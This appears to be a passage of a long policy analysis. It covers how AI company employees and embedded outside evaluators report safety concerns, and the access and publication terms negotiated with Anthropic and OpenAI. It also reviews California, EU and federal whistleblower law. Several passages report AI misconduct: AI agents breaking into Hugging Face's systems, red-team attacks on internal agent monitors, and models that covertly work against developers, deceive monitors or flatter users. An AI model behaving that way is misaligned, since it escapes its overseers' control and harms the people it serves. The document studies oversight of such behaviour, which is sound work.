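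Balesni's approach is to remove secrets from a proposal and ask permission before discussing it. This is a sensible compromise for general questions, but it works less well for concerns about a specific model, because the removed details may be what makes the concern convincing. The employer can also refuse permission, and may be most tempted to do so when the concern is embarrassing.

Companies could avoid some of these disputes by naming the outside experts staff may consult, stating what staff may share with them, and providing an approved channel that keeps a record. The record would help protect employees from false accusations and the company from leaks. It would also let managers read employees' doubts about them, so it would be better for someone outside the management chain to hold it and open it only when there is a specific allegation. Staff would still need an unmonitored way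 to reach a regulator.

A company also has to decide what to do when someone breaks the rules while trying to get advice. It can't ignore deliberate leaks, but dismissing people for unclear or minor breaches affects everyone who remains, even if the company is right about the individuals. In the worked example, fear of dismissal removed more than half the benefit of letting staff escalate their concerns. OpenAI's remaining safety staff don't know exactly what their three colleagues did wrong, so it is safest for them to avoid anything similar, including conversations that the company says it wants them to have.

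## Outside evaluators: what they may see, publish and stop

An AI company can't fire an outside evaluator for criticising it, but it can withdraw the evaluator's access. Companies have largely decided for themselves which evaluators to invite, what to show them and how much of their findings the public may read. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices for months at a time. The terms differ considerably between the two companies, and even between evaluators at the same company.

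### From invited tests to work inside the company

While preparing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early access to a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The team, which later became METR, tested several versions of the model but not the final one, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The team also could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further to bring out particular abilities. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that reliably judging the launched model's dangerous abilities would require testing the final version and fine-tuning it.

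*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, not the audits some people took them for. METR could tell a company about a danger, but its confidentiality agreements gave it no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. Nobody formally expected those findings to inform deployment decisions, and a company did not have to respond to them.

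Invited testing later became routine. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of the model's ability to deceive, work autonomously for long periods, carry out cyberattacks and plan laboratory experiments. In 2026 METR published summaries of its pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Such tests can happen early enough to affect a release. But an evaluator with access only to the model can't see how the company uses it internally, whether the company's monitoring works or whether staff follow the safety framework.

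An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine some of these things. In spring 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to do the same at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

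The two researchers found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. They had much better access than METR had to GPT-4, but readers of the summary still couldn't tell how much had been left out.

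### The September pledges and the White House accord

After the Hugging Face breach, both companies promised outside evaluators more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a September 2026 essay that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

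Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessments. It wanted companies and assessors to agree on scope and access beforehand, and assessors to control their own findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles also give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify when a released model deceives its users, who would be safer if they knew.

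At the end of September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long and voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but Reuters reported that the accord did not specify how companies should arrange such evaluation. An evaluator could not, then, cite the accord to demand a particular document or the right to publish.

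In a post quoted by ITPro, OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls". A fairly narrow assessment could meet that description, which is a much less demanding standard than employee-like access. thezvi noticed that OpenAI's November announcement of its agreements with evaluators mentioned the accord but not Altman's pledge.

More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for outside evaluators to have broad access, independent control of their findings and protection from retaliation. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

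Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

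The companies were afraid that embedded evaluators would take secrets to competitors. They considered having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at another company while embedded. The fear is reasonable, since evaluators can have security problems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

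### METR's agreement with Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced the most generous terms so far. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material, according to Reuters.

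If outside evaluators couldn't question redactions, a company could hide embarrassing evidence by calling it confidential. METR can't publish the redacted evidence, but it can tell readers that Anthropic removed something important without a good reason. Anthropic would then have to defend the redaction or accept the damage to its reputation.

The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by asking its employees to share information with METR. It told them to treat METR's team like colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But an employee with doubts about a manager may still want to know who else will learn of the conversation.

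Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 Risk Report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge.

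Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review. A company might reasonably want to see how a new evaluator handles secrets before trusting it with more. But approval to publish matters most when the findings are bad, and a reviewer that wants to move up a tier, as SecureBio understandably might, could hesitate to reach a harsh conclusion.

The terms Reuters described don't give METR the right to address Anthropic's board or a regulator, to receive an answer before a release, or to delay one. METR can raise concerns in public reports, which regulators may read, but it might not finish a report until the model is in use. Anthropic's internal reporting channel, if evaluators can use it, would help only with breaches of the safety policy.

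### Anthropic's Trust and the choice of reviewers

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. This can partly offset the company's power to choose its own reviewers, because the trustees have no financial stake in the company and so have less reason than executives to prefer a lenient reviewer.

The Trust could also act on a concern from someone with no power of their own. If a tester convinced the trustees that a Risk Report was too optimistic, the trustees could ask for another review without first persuading the chief executive. However, Anthropic's published change log for the policy does not require the trustees to hear the tester, or the company to wait for the review before releasing a model.

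The Trust's approval also gives it less control than choosing the reviewers itself would. Anthropic proposes them, so the trustees can reject a bad candidate but may never learn of a better one. The change log mentions the trustees' approval only for reviewers of Risk Reports and doesn't specify whether they must also approve embedded evaluators such as METR's six employees.

### OpenAI's four agreements

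OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo has the broadest assignment. It will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and test four claims: that training did not encourage this, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months.

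METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on an agreement about its scope.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which are meant to detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat on tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff can read models' raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, but Transluce will publish what it requested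 and whether OpenAI agreed.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. It will monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. It may well make models safer, but an organisation that helps fix a model is badly placed to judge whether the fix was good enough.

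The table compares the three agreements with the most detailed public terms.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which staff can they talk to? | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them | Employees whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| What can the company redact? | Narrow categories of information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
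| Can they discuss the redactions? | Yes, and dispute them publicly | Yes, they can explain the effect on their conclusions | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected their conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (called attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a team had switched off a monitor to meet a deadline, Apollo would have to find evidence in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

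The rule protects a company from being harmed by one employee's misunderstanding. But evaluators talk to employees largely to learn what the records leave out, and they would most often need OpenAI to confirm that information. A published refusal would usefully warn readers, though they might not be able to tell whether OpenAI was hiding a failure or correcting a mistake.

OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold data merely because they might make the company look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise is hard for outsiders to check because the same design can be both sensitive and embarrassing.

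### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce has good reason to present its agreement favourably, so its statement is strong evidence that OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised, at least for that pilot.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging system where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. That would discourage many people from coming forward, especially so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over outside contacts.

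As thezvi pointed out, the four assessments also don't cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such a check could have caught incidents like Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that an assessment cannot be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what evaluators investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators themselves have published most of the terms it criticised. In December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers had warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

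OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for testing safety claims.

These are fair reasons to start with a limited pilot. An organisation can learn something from six weeks of work with a new evaluator, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow up in early 2027 with about eight weeks of broader access. That access would include information on how test results inform release decisions, which is much closer to what a critic of a release would need. But Altman promised employee-like access without mentioning a trial period, and Anthropic had given METR something close to it a month earlier.

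### Reaching OpenAI's board

Transluce has a clear right to escalate disputes over access, redactions or other conditions, first to its contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. If that is not enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

This is valuable because the committee and the full board can delay a release, so Transluce can give evidence to people who can act on it without going through an executive. OpenAI's own employees, whose safety concerns go through Compliance, have no such guarantee.

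But the escalation procedure is for disputes about the conditions of the assessment, and Transluce is assessing OpenAI's tests, not whether a model is safe to release. The published terms include no right for Transluce to go to a regulator, get an answer before a release or delay one. The committee could therefore receive a worrying finding about a model after OpenAI has released it.

The other three evaluators may have a similar route to the board, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists oversight and dispute resolution among its general protocols. The most widely publicised terms for Apollo cover what it may see and publish, not whether OpenAI may release a model.

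Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If it found such a model dangerous, the committee would know but the public would not. If it found that a withheld model behaved well, people who think OpenAI is being too cautious would not have that result to use in arguing for the model's release.

### What METR's reviews have changed

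METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. For the first review, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. By November 2026, METR had published four more reviews.

One review, from May 2026, covered the risk that models might automate AI research and so contribute to a catastrophe. METR (2026) published the original review and an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report along the lines the update anticipated. An evaluator has some influence if it can prompt a company to rewrite its safety argument, even if the company had no formal duty to respond.

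METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability and a survey of how its staff used the models. Readers have to take this evidence on trust. METR had seen some of it through other work, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

METR's November review returned to the subject, examining how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. Because the review was not confidential, it could prompt a public reaction. According to NPR, it raised concern about how close the leading companies were to using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously, and some people called for new regulation.

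These reviews can arrive too late to affect a particular release. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's February report in May, and parts of its August report in October and November. METR may have shared its concerns privately before then, but neither it nor Anthropic has described a case where one of these reviews stopped a release. The reviews mainly help to improve the next risk assessment and give other people evidence they can use in their arguments.

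METR ran a larger exercise that was not tied to any release. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and information about how they used and monitored AI. The report examined whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside the companies.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public version, but METR says they had no editorial control over it. The public version covered several companies at once, which no single company's system card can do. But a company could keep a damaging fact out of it by withholding approval.

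### The Hugging Face investigation

In August 2026, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI initially gave them two days on site, but they ended up with six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

This is a good example of what outsiders can add. If the investigators had accepted the first set of transcripts, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete evidence, even if OpenAI had refused them nothing. They praised the access OpenAI eventually provided, so the gaps may not have been deliberate. Either way, a fixed two-day visit would have produced a worse report.

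The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Even if investigators check the agents' surprising claims, they can't easily find evidence that the agents left out.

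OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. According to Reuters, they also told readers that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

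That does not mean they hid anything important, and they stood by their findings. But they had to weigh the value of a blunter report against the risk that the next company would refuse an investigation. An employee who fears dismissal faces a similar choice. In both cases the company may not need to threaten anyone, because people can work out the likely consequences.

### Money, selection and capacity

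An evaluator is easier to trust when its income doesn't depend on the company it examines. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it should be able to turn down a badly designed assignment without risking its survival.

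Evaluators who refuse payment still depend on the company for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who gets access. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, but a company could use the same process to keep out a persistent critic.

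Companies could reduce this problem by committing to an evaluator for several years, so that one harsh report would not end the relationship. They could also let someone else choose the evaluator, as Anthropic has partly done with its Trust, or have evaluators assigned at random, which researchers have tried in another industry. The evaluators' rights at Anthropic and OpenAI come from agreements with the companies, so either company could offer weaker terms next time unless a law required more.

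Independent evaluators are of limited use if they can't keep up with the material. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them. He thought six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and would leave some things unreviewed. Krell's industry sells this kind of scrutiny, but the Hugging Face investigators had the same problem with the records of a single incident.

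The shortage also makes evaluators less independent of one another. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, has six people inside that company, and is examining OpenAI's largest training run. If its methods miss a particular kind of deception, they may miss it at both companies. Limiting each embedded METR employee to one company at a time would protect secrets, but METR would need more people to do the same work.

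## What the law lets staff and outside bodies do

A company can weaken its own policies and its agreements with evaluators, but it can't repeal a law. So far, legislators have mostly protected people who raise concerns, and have less often required anyone to respond. They have left the power to stop a release with governments and the companies.

### Who can report a danger in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing and following a safety framework.

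The strongest protections are for "covered employees", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

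A covered employee can report that the company has violated the law's transparency rules. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a rule. This second ground addresses the "Right to Warn" signatories' complaint about laws that focus on illegal activity.

But few dangers qualify as catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt wrong could not have used this ground, because a flattering chatbot harms people one at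 a time.

The same limit would probably exclude a more recent case. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Child safety is a serious reason to question a launch, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover it.

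The law also protects covered employees only when they take a concern to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or non-profit evaluators. SB 53 would therefore not have protected the conversations that OpenAI's dismissed researchers had with outside experts, even if they were entirely about catastrophic risks. The researchers' proposals and complaints inside the company have a better claim to protection.

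### Who is left out

An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors. Legislators removed that protection to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

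Dropping contractors from the definition matters because companies often hire outside specialists to attack a model before its release. If a contractor and an employee found the same flaw, SB 53 would protect only the employee for reporting it. An embedded evaluator from METR is not the developer's employee either. The definition doesn't mention former employees, who are often the most willing to speak.

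Staff outside safety roles have partial protection. Under an older section of California's Labor Code, any employee can report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities, and SB 53 leaves that right intact. A product engineer could report that the company had ignored its own safety framework. But if the company had followed every rule and the engineer still thought a model was catastrophically dangerous, SB 53's new protection would not apply.

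If a company dismisses a covered employee who has made a report, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees considerably, because they rarely have access to the company's records of why it acted. A judge can also grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from reporting.

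### The anonymous channel and the board

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report these dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. Employees need only believe in good faith that such a danger or violation exists. The company must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in a report.

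SB 53 removes some discretion from the people who run company hotlines. Under OpenAI's policy, the Compliance team decides whether the board's safety committee should hear a safety concern. But when a covered employee raises a concern through the SB 53 channel, the company must eventually tell the directors, whatever Compliance thinks.

The directors may hear of a concern only after the model is out, as with Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board. The monthly update is also weaker than a right to a reasoned answer. A company could comply by telling the employee that it was still investigating, without explaining why it was releasing the model in the meantime.

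An employee who reports to the Attorney General has even less right to a reply than one who reports inside the company, because SB 53 does not require the office to investigate the report or respond to it. The office may pass reports to legislators, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 it must publish an annual summary of the employee reports it has reviewed, without identifying anyone. The summary would provide some of the figures that AIWI has asked companies to publish.

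SB 53 lets employees seek court orders against retaliation, but it does not entitle them to have a release delayed. It also gives very little help to someone who thinks a company is withholding a model needlessly. Its rule against materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk might help, since it could cover statements that exaggerate the risk as well as those that understate it. But the rule exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so a company would not violate it merely by being too cautious.

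Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models they have withheld. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### Europe's wider protection

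European law protects more people and makes them more likely to get an answer. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants, if they have reasonable grounds to believe their report is true.

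A report must concern a breach of the law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. Someone who thinks such a model's safeguards are too weak can therefore argue that releasing it would break the law.

Employers with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. National authorities have similar deadlines but can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases. The directive defines feedback as information about what the recipient of the report has done or plans to do, and why. This comes close to a right to a reasoned answer, but a company can launch a model well before that answer is due.

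The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, receive updates and answer follow-up questions. The directive's deadlines are for employers and national authorities, so they don't clearly bind the AI Office.

The directive also protects people who go public if they have already reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. This resembles the boldest request in the "Right to Warn" letter, which SB 53 did not grant. But European employment protection is unlikely to help someone dismissed in San Francisco, where many of the people who build these models work.

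### Outside alerts and the power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act lets two outside groups raise concerns formally. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Under Article 89, "downstream providers", which build their own AI systems on another company's model, can file a complaint alleging that the developer has broken the Act. Both must give reasons and describe the facts.

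The Commission may investigate after an alert but does not have to. Neither article gives an evaluator such as METR a right of its own, though the evaluator could share its evidence with the panel. A downstream provider may notice problems that the developer missed, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

If the Commission takes up a concern, it has much stronger powers than the person who raised it. It can demand documents and evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and it can request access to source code for the evaluation. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

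These powers are mainly useful once a model is on the European market or about to reach it. They are poorly suited to a model that a company uses only internally. A downstream provider can't use Article 89 to demand a model that a developer withholds, because declining to sell a model is not in itself a breach of the Act.

The table compares the main rights in force in California and the EU.

| Right | Who holds it | What the recipient must do | Can it stop a release? |
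|---|---|---|---|
| Report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to California's Attorney General | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Nothing specific for the person who reported | SB 53 provides no such power |
| Use a large developer's anonymous channel under SB 53 | The same employees | Send monthly updates and inform officers and directors every quarter | No |
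| Report a breach of the AI Act | People who learn of it through work | Employers and national authorities must give feedback, normally within three months | Only if a regulator acts |
| Send a qualified alert under Article 90 | The scientific panel | The Commission may investigate | Only if the Commission acts |
| File a complaint under Article 89 | Downstream providers | The Act sets no deadline for a decision | Only if the Commission acts |

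Developers can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to make specific people responsible for overseeing systemic risks, managing those risks and checking that the controls work. Those people must have enough money, staff and access to information. The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluation of many models, which gives companies a legal reason to sign access agreements that have so far been voluntary.

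The Code is less demanding about dissent. It asks signatories to promote a healthy "risk culture" in which, for example, staff can challenge decisions about risk, managers remind them of the whistleblowing policy every year, and nobody retaliates against a worker who takes a well-founded concern about systemic risk to the authorities. These are useful standards for judging a company, but an employee could not use them to insist on a meeting with the board before a launch.

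### An outside complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Outside complainants can demand little under SB 53, as a dispute in February 2026 shows. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group said the model had reached the high-risk threshold but that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before deployment.

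The allegation was serious because SB 53 turns a company's promises into legal duties. A large developer can choose much of what goes into its framework, but it can face a penalty if it doesn't follow it. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

OpenAI said it had complied with the law and that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI had said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. On that reading, a model could be very good at hacking but, without that autonomy, not need them. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

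The Midas Project has the better argument about timing. If a company can settle the meaning of its own rule in the report that announces a release, the rule does little to constrain that release. SB 53 lets a company change its framework, but the company must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. A regulator could resolve whether OpenAI had changed its rule or only explained it.

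Only California's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. His office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. This is normal for prosecutors, who may need to keep an inquiry secret, but it left the Midas Project unable to find out whether anyone was examining its complaint. The law did not entitle it to a decision.

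SB 53 separately lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but is not required to review those from the public. The Midas Project's complaint was about missing safeguards, so it would not have qualified as an incident unless something had already gone wrong.

Fortune reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars if an investigation proved the allegations. A total that high would take several violations, because the law allows at most $1 million for each. Such sums would be small for OpenAI, which might worry more about the damage to its reputation. Any penalty would come after the release, and SB 53 gave the Midas Project no way to delay the model while someone checked its claim.

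An OpenAI employee making the same complaint would have been in a somewhat stronger position, but still could not have required OpenAI to wait. They could have cited internal records showing which safeguards existed, and the law would have protected them from retaliation. A covered employee who used the internal channel would also have received monthly updates.

### OpenAI's undertakings to two states

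The attorneys general of California and Delaware have gained more influence over OpenAI's releases by negotiating with it. OpenAI needed their cooperation to restructure its for-profit business in October 2025, because both states oversee its non-profit parent. In return, it accepted conditions on how it would govern safety.

The most important term that Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, announced lets the Safety and Security Committee require OpenAI to mitigate risks, up to and including halting a release. The committee can do so even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This is broader than the power to delay a release that OpenAI had described earlier.

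OpenAI also agreed that directors of the for-profit company would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. A tester who persuaded a director that a model was dangerous would therefore not have to show that delaying it made commercial sense.

The undertakings strengthen OpenAI's gatekeeper but don't give staff or evaluators a right to bring concerns to it. The committee's power to halt a launch doesn't help an employee whose concern never gets past Compliance. But if executives launched a model after the committee had told them not to, an employee could tell the attorneys general that OpenAI had broken a promise it made to them. That would be much easier to investigate than a complaint of poor judgement.

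### Other state laws and proposals

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report safety incidents within 72 hours and register with a new office in the state's financial regulator. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act much closer to California's law.

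New York's general whistleblower law is broader than SB 53 in some respects. It covers former employees and independent contractors, and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not they work on safety. Whistleblowers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. California's legislators could have used this law as a model if they had wanted to keep contractors in SB 53.

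Illinois has its own law on frontier models, SB 315. In California, two bills from 2025 cover those who check AI companies. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection in court. Certification would have been voluntary, so a developer could have released a model without it. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill would give an auditor the final say over a release, but a register could help a company's board avoid hiring an auditor with a record of lenient work.

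### The federal whistleblower bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect many of the people whom SB 53 omits. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and contractors of any company, whatever their role.

The bill protects people who report a violation of federal law related to AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Because it does not require 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the dismissed executive's concerns about child safety would have had a much better chance of qualifying.

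The bill also protects reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. By his own account, Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's directors was about such weaknesses. The bill would probably have covered the memo, because it protects reports to people inside the company with authority to act. It would not have covered his sharing a document with three outside researchers, because it protects outside reports only if they go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress.

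Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could usually sue in federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. An employer could not use a contract to make staff give up these rights or take their case to private arbitration first. This rule would address the kind of exit agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign.

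The bill would make it safer to raise concerns, but it would not require a manager or member of Congress who received a warning to respond, or give anyone the power to delay a release. It was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September, Grassley had tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block.

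### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a second federal bill, takes almost the opposite approach. Introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July 2026, it would let the government stop a model and give outside verifiers a formal way to ask it to. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes how this would work.

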